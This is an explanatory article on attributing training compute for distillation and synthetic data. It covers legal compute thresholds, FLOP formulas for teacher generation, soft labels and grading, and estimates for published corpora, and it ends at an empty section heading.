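# Attributing compute for distillation and synthetic training data

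## Training compute, thresholds and models that learn from other models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use it as a first indicator of how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be, and they impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount. Training compute was fairly simple to count when developers trained models mostly on text that people had written. Many models now learn partly from material that other models produce. Producing that material takes computation, as did training the models that produce it. Regulators and statisticians therefore have to decide how much of that computation to count toward the new model's total.

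### What a training run costs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. A forward pass is one run of the model over a token, from input to prediction. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer compares the prediction with the actual next token and calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

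Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about a thousand A100s would need a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would need longer, because training runs fall well short of a chip's rated speed.

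Two rules of thumb turn a model's size into a FLOP count. In a forward pass, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication (by an incoming value) and one addition (into a running sum), which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass contains two calculations of the same size. One finds how the error changes with each parameter; the other finds how it changes with the values passed between the model's layers, so that the computer can carry the error back to earlier layers. That adds 4 FLOP, for 6 in all:

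Training a model ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Running a model ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Only active parameters count because in some designs, known as mixtures of experts, each token passes through only a small part of the model, and the idle parameters require no computation for that token. Both rules leave out some computation, mainly the comparisons a model makes between distant tokens, which grow with the length of the text. The rules can estimate a model's compute to within a factor of about two, but they are too rough to determine whether a model within a few percent of a legal limit exceeds it.

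The arithmetic can be checked against the European Commission's guidelines, which treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission describes that amount as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the rule, training a model of that size on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23 FLOP. A model with a hundred billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP on the same text.

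### Why lawmakers count operations

The case for counting compute rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls in a regular way as developers use more compute for training. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and that a cloud company can check the figure without learning the model's design. They also note that compute costs money, so a high threshold mostly spares small firms. California's legislators wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law.

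Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy. They want to use a compute threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, then choose precautions based on tests of what those models can do.

As of December 2026 the thresholds stand as follows.

- In the European Union, under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.
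- In California, a "frontier model" is one whose developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, a definition set out in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.
- New York will apply the same figure from 1 January 2027, under a bill from the New York State Senate (2026) that rewrote the state's RAISE Act.
- Illinois will do so from the same day under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, although the largest developers' duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits wait until 2028, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

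A federal threshold of 10^26, which President Biden set by executive order in 2023, lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A provider whose model crosses the European threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may contest the model's classification by arguing that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and governments. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition. The act requires it to consider how easily a developer can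 tell in advance that the law will apply and how easily an outsider can verify this, both of which become harder when the count includes another model's computation.

For some years, exactly what counted as training compute mattered little. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the first long run over a huge body of text) accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an essay by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training. They estimated that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training.

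One of their arguments looks weaker now. They hold that developers cannot easily evade a threshold, because cutting compute also cuts capability. They limit this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm", and they expect methods to improve gradually across the whole field. But a developer with access to a strong model can change the method abruptly by training a new model to learn from the strong one. Small models trained this way can outperform what their own training compute would suggest.

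### Learning from another model

Suppose a company owns a large model that performs well but costs too much to run for millions of users. The company can use distillation to train a smaller model, called the student, to imitate the large one, called the teacher. It runs the teacher over a big collection of ordinary text and records the probability the teacher gives each possible next token at every position. It then trains the student to produce the same probabilities.

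Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. A developer might ask one model for a hundred thousand arithmetic problems with worked solutions and mix them into another model's training text.

Distillation and synthetic data overlap when a developer trains a student model on a teacher's written answers to make it behave like the teacher. Epoch AI reserves the term "knowledge distillation" for learning from the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, and discusses learning from written text under synthetic data. Many researchers use "distillation" for both and call learning from logits "soft-label distillation".

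Finished text and probabilities carry different amounts of information. Take the words "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%, with the remaining 1% spread over everything else in its vocabulary. A student that trains on the finished sentence gets one fact from this position, that "Canberra" came next. A student that trains on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a tempting mistake and that "banana" is hardly an answer at all. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v, and q(v) the student's, the quantities that training tries to reduce are:

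Learning from text: −log q(the token that appears)

Learning from probabilities: −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If the teacher generates the text by sampling each token from p, the first formula equals the second on average. The text is then a noisy sample of the full probabilities, so a student generally needs more of it to learn the same thing. But text is much easier to get, because anyone with access to a chatbot can collect its answers, while getting the full probabilities usually requires the teacher's parameters or its owner's cooperation.

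Distillation is older than today's language models. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work that compressed groups of models into one. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers softened those probabilities by dividing the large network's scores by a constant called the temperature. This helped the small network learn from differences among the unlikely answers, such as that a particular 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7.

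Language researchers took up the method within a few years. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% excludes BERT's own training, without which DistilBERT could not have been made, and this illustrates why attribution is contentious.

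Distillation is now routine among the leading developers, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Microsoft trained phi-4 on a large amount of text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, but notes that phi-4 is a relatively extreme case. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot had models generate entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes, which makes it hard to say what counts as data.

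### Four amounts that could count

When a developer trains a student on a teacher's output, computation goes into the result in four places.

- Own training compute is the cost of the student's forward and backward passes, about 6 FLOP per active parameter of the student for each token it trains on.
- Generation compute is what the teacher spends producing text or probabilities for the student. The teacher only runs forward, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per active parameter of the teacher for each token.
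- Grading compute is what models spend filtering, scoring or checking candidate training data, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter of the grading model for each token it processes. Developers incur it on the samples they throw away as well as on those they keep.
- Teacher training compute is the cost of training the teacher in the first place, again at about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, with the teacher's size and the teacher's training data in the formula.

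Generating a token takes more compute than training on it once if the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, because generation takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training takes about 6. Either total can still be larger, since the student may train on the same synthetic text several times or get most of its training text from elsewhere. Teacher training compute is often the largest of the four when the teacher is a big general-purpose model. It is also the hardest to assign, because the teacher's developer used it whether or not anyone went on to train this student, and the same teacher may serve many other students and millions of ordinary users. Graders pose a smaller version of this problem, because somebody had to train them too.

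An attribution rule specifies which of the four amounts count toward the student's reported total. The rules now in use differ. The EU counts generation but not the teacher's training. The three American states count the "original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and their definitions don't mention synthetic data or distillation. Epoch AI, whose estimates of training compute researchers often cite, counts pre-training and post-training (the later stages that refine the model) but not synthetic data generation. One student can therefore have several correct totals, and near a threshold, whether the law applies depends on which total is used.

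Leaving out the teacher's compute makes a training-compute figure worse at predicting what the student can do, because much of the student's capability came from the teacher. But a threshold is also useful because a developer can calculate the figure in advance and an outsider can check it, and both become harder with each amount included from someone else's data centre. How many of the four amounts of compute should count towards the student's total depends partly on which purpose takes priority, and partly on how much each amount contributes and how well anyone can measure it.

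## Estimating the compute a teacher spends producing training data

A developer that runs its own teacher can estimate generation compute from the teacher's active parameters and the number of tokens it processes. The number of tokens is harder to determine because it depends on how the student learns. The teacher may write text, supply probabilities for existing text, or score the student's own text.

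### Text the teacher writes

The usual 2 FLOP per active parameter apply to the tokens the teacher reads as well as those it writes:

Generation compute for text ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

A model uses the same amount of compute per token to read as to write, because each token passes through the network once. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and runs a forward pass over only that token to predict the next. It does not reprocess the earlier text, because the software keeps the intermediate results from that text in memory.

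A teacher uses compute to process the tokens it reads as well as those it writes, and the tokens it reads are easy to overlook. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters turns a 1,000-token web page into 500 tokens of questions and answers, following 200 tokens of instructions. It processes 1,700 tokens, which takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 1,700, or about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP. Counting only the 500 output tokens gives 4 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a third of the total.

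Three things complicate the token count.

**Long contexts.** The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens. In a standard design, these add about 4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens operations for each new token, where the width is how many values the model passes between layers for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Its extra compute per token equals that of an ordinary forward pass after about 98,000 tokens, but averages only about 4% of it over a text of 8,000 tokens. In a study of training compute thresholds for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation for training this model, mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and the results differed by about 6%. The simple formula is therefore accurate enough for a teacher that rewrites web pages,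 but it would clearly undercount the compute of one that reads whole code repositories.

**Hidden reasoning.** Many models write out their working before they answer. A token of working takes as much compute as a token of the answer, even if the developer discards the working and trains the student only on the answer. If a teacher reasons for 4,500 tokens and then answers in 500, counting only the answer gives a total that is too low by a factor of ten. Ordinary rewriting can involve hidden reasoning too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt behind REWIRE, a corpus of rewritten web pages. The prompt has the model put its thinking between one pair of markers and the improved page between another.

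**Cached prompts.** Caching lowers the count when many requests begin with the same words, because the software can process that opening once and reuse the results. The saving depends on the order of the prompt. Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in four formats, using prompts that put the instructions first and the page last. Software could reuse the results for the short instructions, but it would have to process the page again for each format. If the page came first, the software could process it once for all four formats.

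### The example model

In a hypothetical example, a student with 30 billion active parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 400 billion active parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 2.5 trillion of them for the student's training data. The rest of that data is ordinary text. The prompts are short enough to ignore.

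| Amount | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Own training compute | 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Generation compute, if the teacher writes text | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 8 × 10^24 |
| Generation compute, if it supplies soft labels instead | 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Teacher training compute | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Writing the text takes more than twice as much compute as training the student, although the written text makes up only an eighth of what the student trains on. The ratio follows from the two formulas:

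Generation ÷ own training = (teacher's active parameters ÷ (3 × student's active parameters)) × (tokens the teacher processes ÷ tokens the student trains on)

Here that is 400/90 × 10/20, or about 2.2.

The student's training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adding the generation compute brings the total to 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly over the threshold. If the true generation compute were 20% lower than estimated, the total would be about 10^25 FLOP.

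### Soft labels

In soft-label distillation the teacher writes nothing and only runs over the student's training text, so the number of tokens is simply the number the student trains on:

Generation compute for soft labels ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × student's training tokens

For the example model, this takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as generating text, because the teacher has to process all 20 trillion tokens.

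Developers often mix the two kinds of learning. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the student's loss as

(1 − λ) × loss on the actual next token + λ × loss on the teacher's probabilities

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. (They also include a small term that keeps training stable.) Lowering λ reduces the teacher's influence but does not reduce its compute. At λ = 0.1 the teacher still runs over every token. To save compute, the developer has to leave the teacher out for part of the text.

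Researchers do not always include the teacher's compute when they compare students. In one set of experiments, Busbridge and colleagues trained students of different sizes with equal compute, counting only the standard compute for training the student. With the same compute, a student half the size trains on twice as many tokens, and so needs twice as much computation from the teacher. The largest teacher in that set had 7.75 billion parameters, and its forward passes for a one-billion-parameter student would take about 2.6 times as much compute as the student's own training. Leaving out the teacher's compute suits a study of how students learn, but it means that "equal compute" covers only part of the total.

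If the student trains on the same text several times, the developer can either run the teacher again each time, which adds to generation compute, or store the teacher's probabilities. Storing all of them is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, 20 trillion positions would fill about five billion gigabytes. A developer can instead store probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position.

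### On-policy distillation

A student that learns only from finished examples gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. After making one, it has to continue a text unlike those it trained on, a problem called exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these per-token scores as a dense reward. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the student may get only one grade for a whole answer.

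If p(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v and q(v) the student's, a common quantity to reduce is the reverse KL divergence:

Σ q(v) log (q(v) / p(v)), summed over the vocabulary

The reverse KL divergence between student and teacher is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher assigns low probability. LMSYS (2026), in a post about the training software Miles, describes two ways to approximate it. The teacher can score only the token that the student generated, or it can score several of the student's candidate tokens at each position. The choice makes little difference to the FLOP count, since a single forward pass gives the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

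Each token of the student's answer takes three steps:

1. The student writes it, at 2 FLOP per active parameter of the student.
2. The teacher scores it, at 2 FLOP per active parameter of the teacher.
3. The student trains on it, at 6 FLOP per active parameter of the student.

With the example model's sizes, the total is about 1.04 trillion FLOP per token, and the teacher accounts for 77% of it. Prompts add a little more because both models process them. The usual estimate of the student's own training compute, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, leaves out the compute the student uses to generate text, which would increase that estimate by a third.

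The total may still be small. If the example student wrote ten billion tokens this way, the whole procedure would take about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the student's own training compute. The effect on the student's abilities could be much larger than that share suggests. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced a result of the Qwen3 team, matching the performance of reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute.

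### Why chip-hours can give a different answer

An auditor may have no token counts, only records of how many chips ran and for how long. The calculation is then:

FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60% for training language models. They compared chip-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute for 23 models and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

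Text generation usually has lower utilisation because chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format common in training. It can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which is 1.7 trillion parameters at two bytes each. When a model generates a single text, the chip has to fetch every active parameter for each new token and performs only two operations per parameter, so it reaches about 3.4 trillion FLOP per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Developers raise utilisation by generating many texts at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times per fetch. But the chip must also store and fetch intermediate results for each text, which limits the gain. Training and soft labelling are less affected because the chip can process all the tokens of an existing text together.

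Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation, they assume 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. Across the full range of 1 to 20%, FLOP estimates for the same number of hours could differ by a factor of twenty.

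Suppose the example developer's records show 20 million H100-hours of generation. At 5% utilisation that is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 20% it is 1.4 × 10^25. Adding the student's own training gives a total between 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25, so the records alone are not enough to determine whether the model passes the EU threshold.

The size of the generating model also matters, because small models seem to use chips less fully. Niklaus and colleagues found that moving up to a model with 12 or 27 billion parameters increased chip time by a factor of 5 to 10, while the formula predicts 12 to 27 times as much computation as for a one-billion-parameter model. Applying one utilisation figure to all generators would therefore overstate the compute of the small ones. The number format can change the estimate by another factor of two, since chips typically run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as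 in 16-bit.

Most of the disagreement between chip-hour and token-count estimates would disappear if the developer measured utilisation during the generation run, but published estimates usually have to assume a value. Chip-hours do, however, include work that a count of finished tokens misses, such as failed jobs and rejected samples.

### What published corpora cost

Epoch AI's estimate for phi-4, already somewhat dated, is that generating the synthetic data took 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. Epoch AI gives no calculation, but the figure can be roughly checked. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which makes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and a quarter of that is 2.1 × 10^23. Microsoft counted about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text. Generating them would take that much compute if GPT-4o had about 260 billion active parameters, or about 130 billion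 if it read as many tokens as it wrote. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the 25% is plausible but could easily be off by a factor of two.

More recent projects have published both token counts and chip-hours. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web pages, and collected figures for REWIRE and for Cosmopedia, an earlier corpus that a model wrote from scratch. The table compares the two estimation methods. The FLOP figures are calculated here from the published tokens and hours, using the H100's peak 16-bit throughput.

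| Corpus | Generator (active parameters) | Tokens written | H100-hours | FLOP from tokens written | FLOP from hours, at 5–20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B (13 billion) | 25 billion | over 10,000 | 0.65 × 10^21 | 1.8–7.1 × 10^21 |
| SYNTH | mainly Gemma 3 12B (12 billion) | 80 billion | 6,145 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1.1–4.4 × 10^21 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 486 billion | 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 2.6–10 × 10^21 |
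| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion) | 400 billion | 352,000 | 56 × 10^21 | 63–250 × 10^21 |

For each corpus, the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of four to eleven. In three of the four rows, the estimate from tokens written is below the whole range estimated from chip-hours. Missing input tokens probably explain part of this gap, though very low utilisation would also produce it.

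FinePhrase shows how much input tokens could add to the estimate. Niklaus and colleagues report the number of output tokens and the chip-hours, but their main text omits the number of input tokens. The corpus has 1.35 billion samples averaging 360 tokens each. If a web page and its instructions averaged 1,000 tokens, processing the input would take 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, almost three times as much as generating the output. The total would be 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP, well within the range estimated from chip-hours. The developers also used speculative decoding, in which software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them in one pass. Wrong guesses use computation but are not included in the token count.

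SYNTH's developers estimate that it took 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 20% utilisation. They do not say how many tokens the generators read, although some tasks involved up to ten retrieved passages. They also exclude the compute for running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 133 million tokens to train the generators. Google has not published that model's size, but even with a trillion active parameters, writing those tokens would add only about 6%. Development is a larger omission, since producing the final corpus took only 38% of the project's 16,044 chip-hours. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out experiments that do not feed into the final model, which seems reasonable but requires developers to record those experiments separately. Niklaus and colleagues, however, list 4,000 hours for SYNTH, about a third less than its developers report for the final corpus.

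How large these amounts are relative to training depends on the student. The SYNTH team trained a model with about 600 million parameters in 843 chip-hours. They divided the chip-hours spent on the corpus equally among the four models they trained on it, so this model's share was 1,536, almost twice its own training. If it had been the only model, the corpus would have taken about seven times as many chip-hours as the training. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), data generation, including training the generator with reinforcement learning, took 26.7% of total chip-hours for a student with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. If the example student, with 30 billion parameters, trained once on all of FinePhrase, generation would take about 7% as much compute as that training, using the estimate of 6.2 × 10^21.

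A larger generator doesn't always produce more useful data, so when the teacher is rewriting existing text, generation compute is a poor measure of what the student gains. Niklaus and colleagues trained students on pages rewritten by Google's Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Their largest student, with 6.2 billion parameters, averaged 16.85 on benchmarks with a one-billion-parameter generator and 16.69 with a 27-billion-parameter one. REWIRE's more complicated prompt was an exception, and worked better with a four-billion-parameter generator than with a smaller one. These students trained on only 21 billion tokens, and the generators were rewriting information already on the page. I would expect the teacher's size to matter more when it has to solve difficult problems.

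All four corpora took little compute compared with legal thresholds. Even the highest estimate for REWIRE is only 2.5% of the EU threshold. Larger corpora exist. NVIDIA describes a pipeline that can generate 2 trillion tokens, which would take 4 × 10^21 FLOP per billion active parameters in the generator, excluding the compute used to process input. The leading developers' own figures are mostly unknown. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest includes synthetic data generation, experiments and unreleased models.

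## Compute spent on discarded samples, filtering and grading

Developers often have a teacher write more text than the student will train on. They grade the text, keep the best of it and throw the rest away, a method called rejection sampling. A rejected answer takes as much compute to write as an accepted one of the same length. The cost of each kept token therefore depends on the acceptance rate, the share of generated tokens that the developer keeps:

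Generation compute per kept token ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters ÷ acceptance rate

The developer of the example model keeps 2.5 trillion of the teacher's 10 trillion tokens, an acceptance rate of 25%. Generating one token with the teacher takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so each kept token takes four times that, or 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP. Training the student on it once takes 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP.

If a grader with 70 billion active parameters processes all 10 trillion tokens the teacher generates, grading adds 2 × 70 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

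| What the developer counts | Generation and grading (FLOP) | Total with the student's own training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tokens it keeps | 2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| All the tokens the teacher writes | 8 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| All the tokens, plus grading | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Counting only the kept tokens leaves the model well below the EU threshold, while the other two counts put it above. It also means that stricter filtering lowers the reported compute. If the developer kept 1 trillion of the same 10 trillion tokens, its reported generation compute would fall from 2 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^23, although the teacher would have used the same amount of compute and the student would probably have received better data.

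### What sets the acceptance rate

If the developer generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the best, the acceptance rate is about 1/n. If it keeps every correct answer, the rate depends on how often the teacher succeeds. A teacher that solves a problem half the time needs two attempts on average to produce a correct solution, and one that solves it 1% of the time needs a hundred. Hard problems can therefore take up most of the compute. If the teacher makes ten attempts at each problem that it solves 10% of the time, it will produce no correct answer for about 35% of them.

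The rate has to be measured in tokens, because kept and rejected answers may differ in length. If a developer keeps one answer in four, and kept answers average 500 tokens while rejected ones average 1,000, it keeps only a seventh of the tokens.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, generated more than 66,000 training examples for prompts with checkable constraints when it developed Tülu 3, a family of models made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 (*Tulu 3*, 2024). Programs then checked whether the preferred answer in each example met its constraints, and about 26,000 examples passed, an acceptance rate of 39%. Training on the filtered set raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark by only one point and slightly lowered the average across all benchmarks, so the team used the unfiltered set. This kept about 2.5 times as many examples for the same generation compute.

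The Tülu team also tried rejection sampling in its usual form, with a model generating several answers to each prompt and a grader picking the best. They dropped it because the gains were minimal for the compute required. They thought strong graders were vital and found that publicly available models could have trouble picking the best answer. So data with a low acceptance rate takes more compute to produce, but the student doesn't necessarily learn more from it.

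Rejected answers can also be training data. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for this purpose, has four graded answers to each prompt. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the version used to train the chat model Zephyr-7B pairs the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three at random, so half of the graded answers go unused.

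### Classifiers that sort web pages

Graders range from programs that use almost no model compute to large language models that write out their reasons. Developers run the simplest graders over ordinary web text. For example, DCLM-baseline, a public corpus of 3.6 trillion tokens, is the top 10% of a larger collection as ranked by a fastText classifier, a very small model that scores text by its words and short phrases.

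*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a much larger effort, in which Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web pages, containing 24 trillion tokens, by subject, type and quality so that developers could select pages with simple filters. Its classifier had half a billion parameters and ran on 512 AMD MI300X chips for about a week, or roughly 90,000 chip-hours. If the classifier read every page in full and wrote its usual 51 tokens of labels for each, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.25% of the EU threshold. That would mean the chips ran at about 6% of their peak 16-bit speed.

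Essential AI distilled this classifier from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, by training it to copy the larger model's labels. Qwen2.5-32B generated 791 tokens about each page. Running it over all 23.6 billion pages would have taken about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over a hundred times as much as the small classifier took and more than a quarter of the EU threshold. Filtering takes little compute mainly because developers choose graders that need little per page.

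The project also shows why the compute used to make a grader should be listed separately from the compute used to run it. The FLOP figures below are calculated from the published token counts, assuming pages of average length.

| Stage | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B labels 104.6 million sample pages | 190 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| The small classifier trains on those labels | 82 billion | 2.5 × 10^20 |
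| The small classifier labels all 23.6 billion pages | 25 trillion | 2.5 × 10^22 |

Compared with running the classifier, training it took only about 1% as much compute, but producing the training labels took about half as much. The true figure for the labels is higher, because the team ran the large model over the sample pages twice to add categories. These figures exclude the original training of the two Qwen models. Essential AI expects the compute used for labelling to be spread over many users as others build on the dataset. A developer that downloads the labelled pages uses almost no compute to grade them.

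### Models that grade answers

Grading answers can take more compute than writing them. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models answer each one, which produced 255,864 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. Grading all four answers to a prompt together made the scores more consistent. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each answer in a separate step.

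On average, the dataset's prompts have 185 tokens, its answers 305 and its critiques 143. The answering models therefore processed about 125 million tokens, including the 78 million they wrote. If GPT-4 graded the four qualities one at a time, it read each prompt and its answers four times, and then again for the critiques. It would then have processed about 520 million tokens, four times as many as the answering models, excluding the grading instructions and the written reasons. The example grader, which reads each token once and writes nothing, is therefore a low estimate for this style of grading.

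Reward models are cheaper to run because they read an answer and return a single number. Developers train them on preference pairs by maximising

log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Cui and colleagues trained one with 13 billion parameters on GPT-4's scores and several other datasets. In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to grade every new answer the student writes, so the cost of running it grows with the length of the run. Training the reward model is a one-off cost. For the smallest Tülu model, with 8 billion parameters, it took 72 chip-hours, compared with 520 for the reinforcement learning run.

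Epoch AI argues that the metrics regulators use don't count this compute at all, although the quality of a reward model largely determines what a student gains from reinforcement learning. It cites OpenAI's researchers, who credited their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to reward models and a "universal verifier".

For some tasks, a program can grade answers by comparing the final number in a solution with the known answer, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof line by line. These checks need ordinary processor time but little or no model compute. The Tülu paper used them for mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints, and found that adding a reward model's scores to the program's grades made the results noisier. Grading by program does not reduce the compute spent on generating answers, because the model still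 has to write every attempt, including those the program rejects.

Even where a program cannot do the grading, a grading model that uses more compute may add little. The Tülu team had five models grade responses to the same 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and trained a model on each set of grades. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as the grader, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model uses about a sixth as much compute per token as the 405B model. Grading compute can therefore vary several-fold between students of nearly equal ability.

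### Preference training in Tülu 405B

Erben and colleagues use the largest Tülu model, with 405 billion parameters, to show how small these amounts can be compared with pre-training. The Tülu team had a pool of models answer each prompt, including an earlier version of the Tülu model for some prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team paired preferred answers with rejected ones. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

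Each token takes 6 FLOP per parameter for training and 2 for the frozen copy. With 150 million tokens, Erben and colleagues get

8 × 405 billion × 150 million ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The base model's training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much. The paper reports that the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. It calls this a marginal improvement but adds that such methods can strengthen particular abilities considerably.

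The scores of 58.2 and 61.2 almost certainly belong to a much smaller model than the 405B. The Tülu team ran that comparison with its 8B model, and its 70B model scored higher than both even before preference training. With the final recipe, preference training raised the 8B model's average from 60.1 to 64.4 and the 70B model's from 72.6 to 75.9. A gain of three or four points is well supported at those sizes, but 58.2 and 61.2 are not evidence about the 405B model.

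The figure of 5 × 10^20 FLOP also excludes the compute used to generate and grade the answers. If the 150 million tokens are mostly answers, and the team kept two of every four answers, the pool of models generated about 300 million tokens. GPT-4o rated four qualities with a separate prompt for each, so it would have processed about 1.2 billion tokens. If GPT-4o has 200 billion active parameters, grading would take 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about as much as the preference training. The total would still be only around 10^21 FLOP, too little to affect whether the model passes a threshold.

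### Whether a developer can count what it discards

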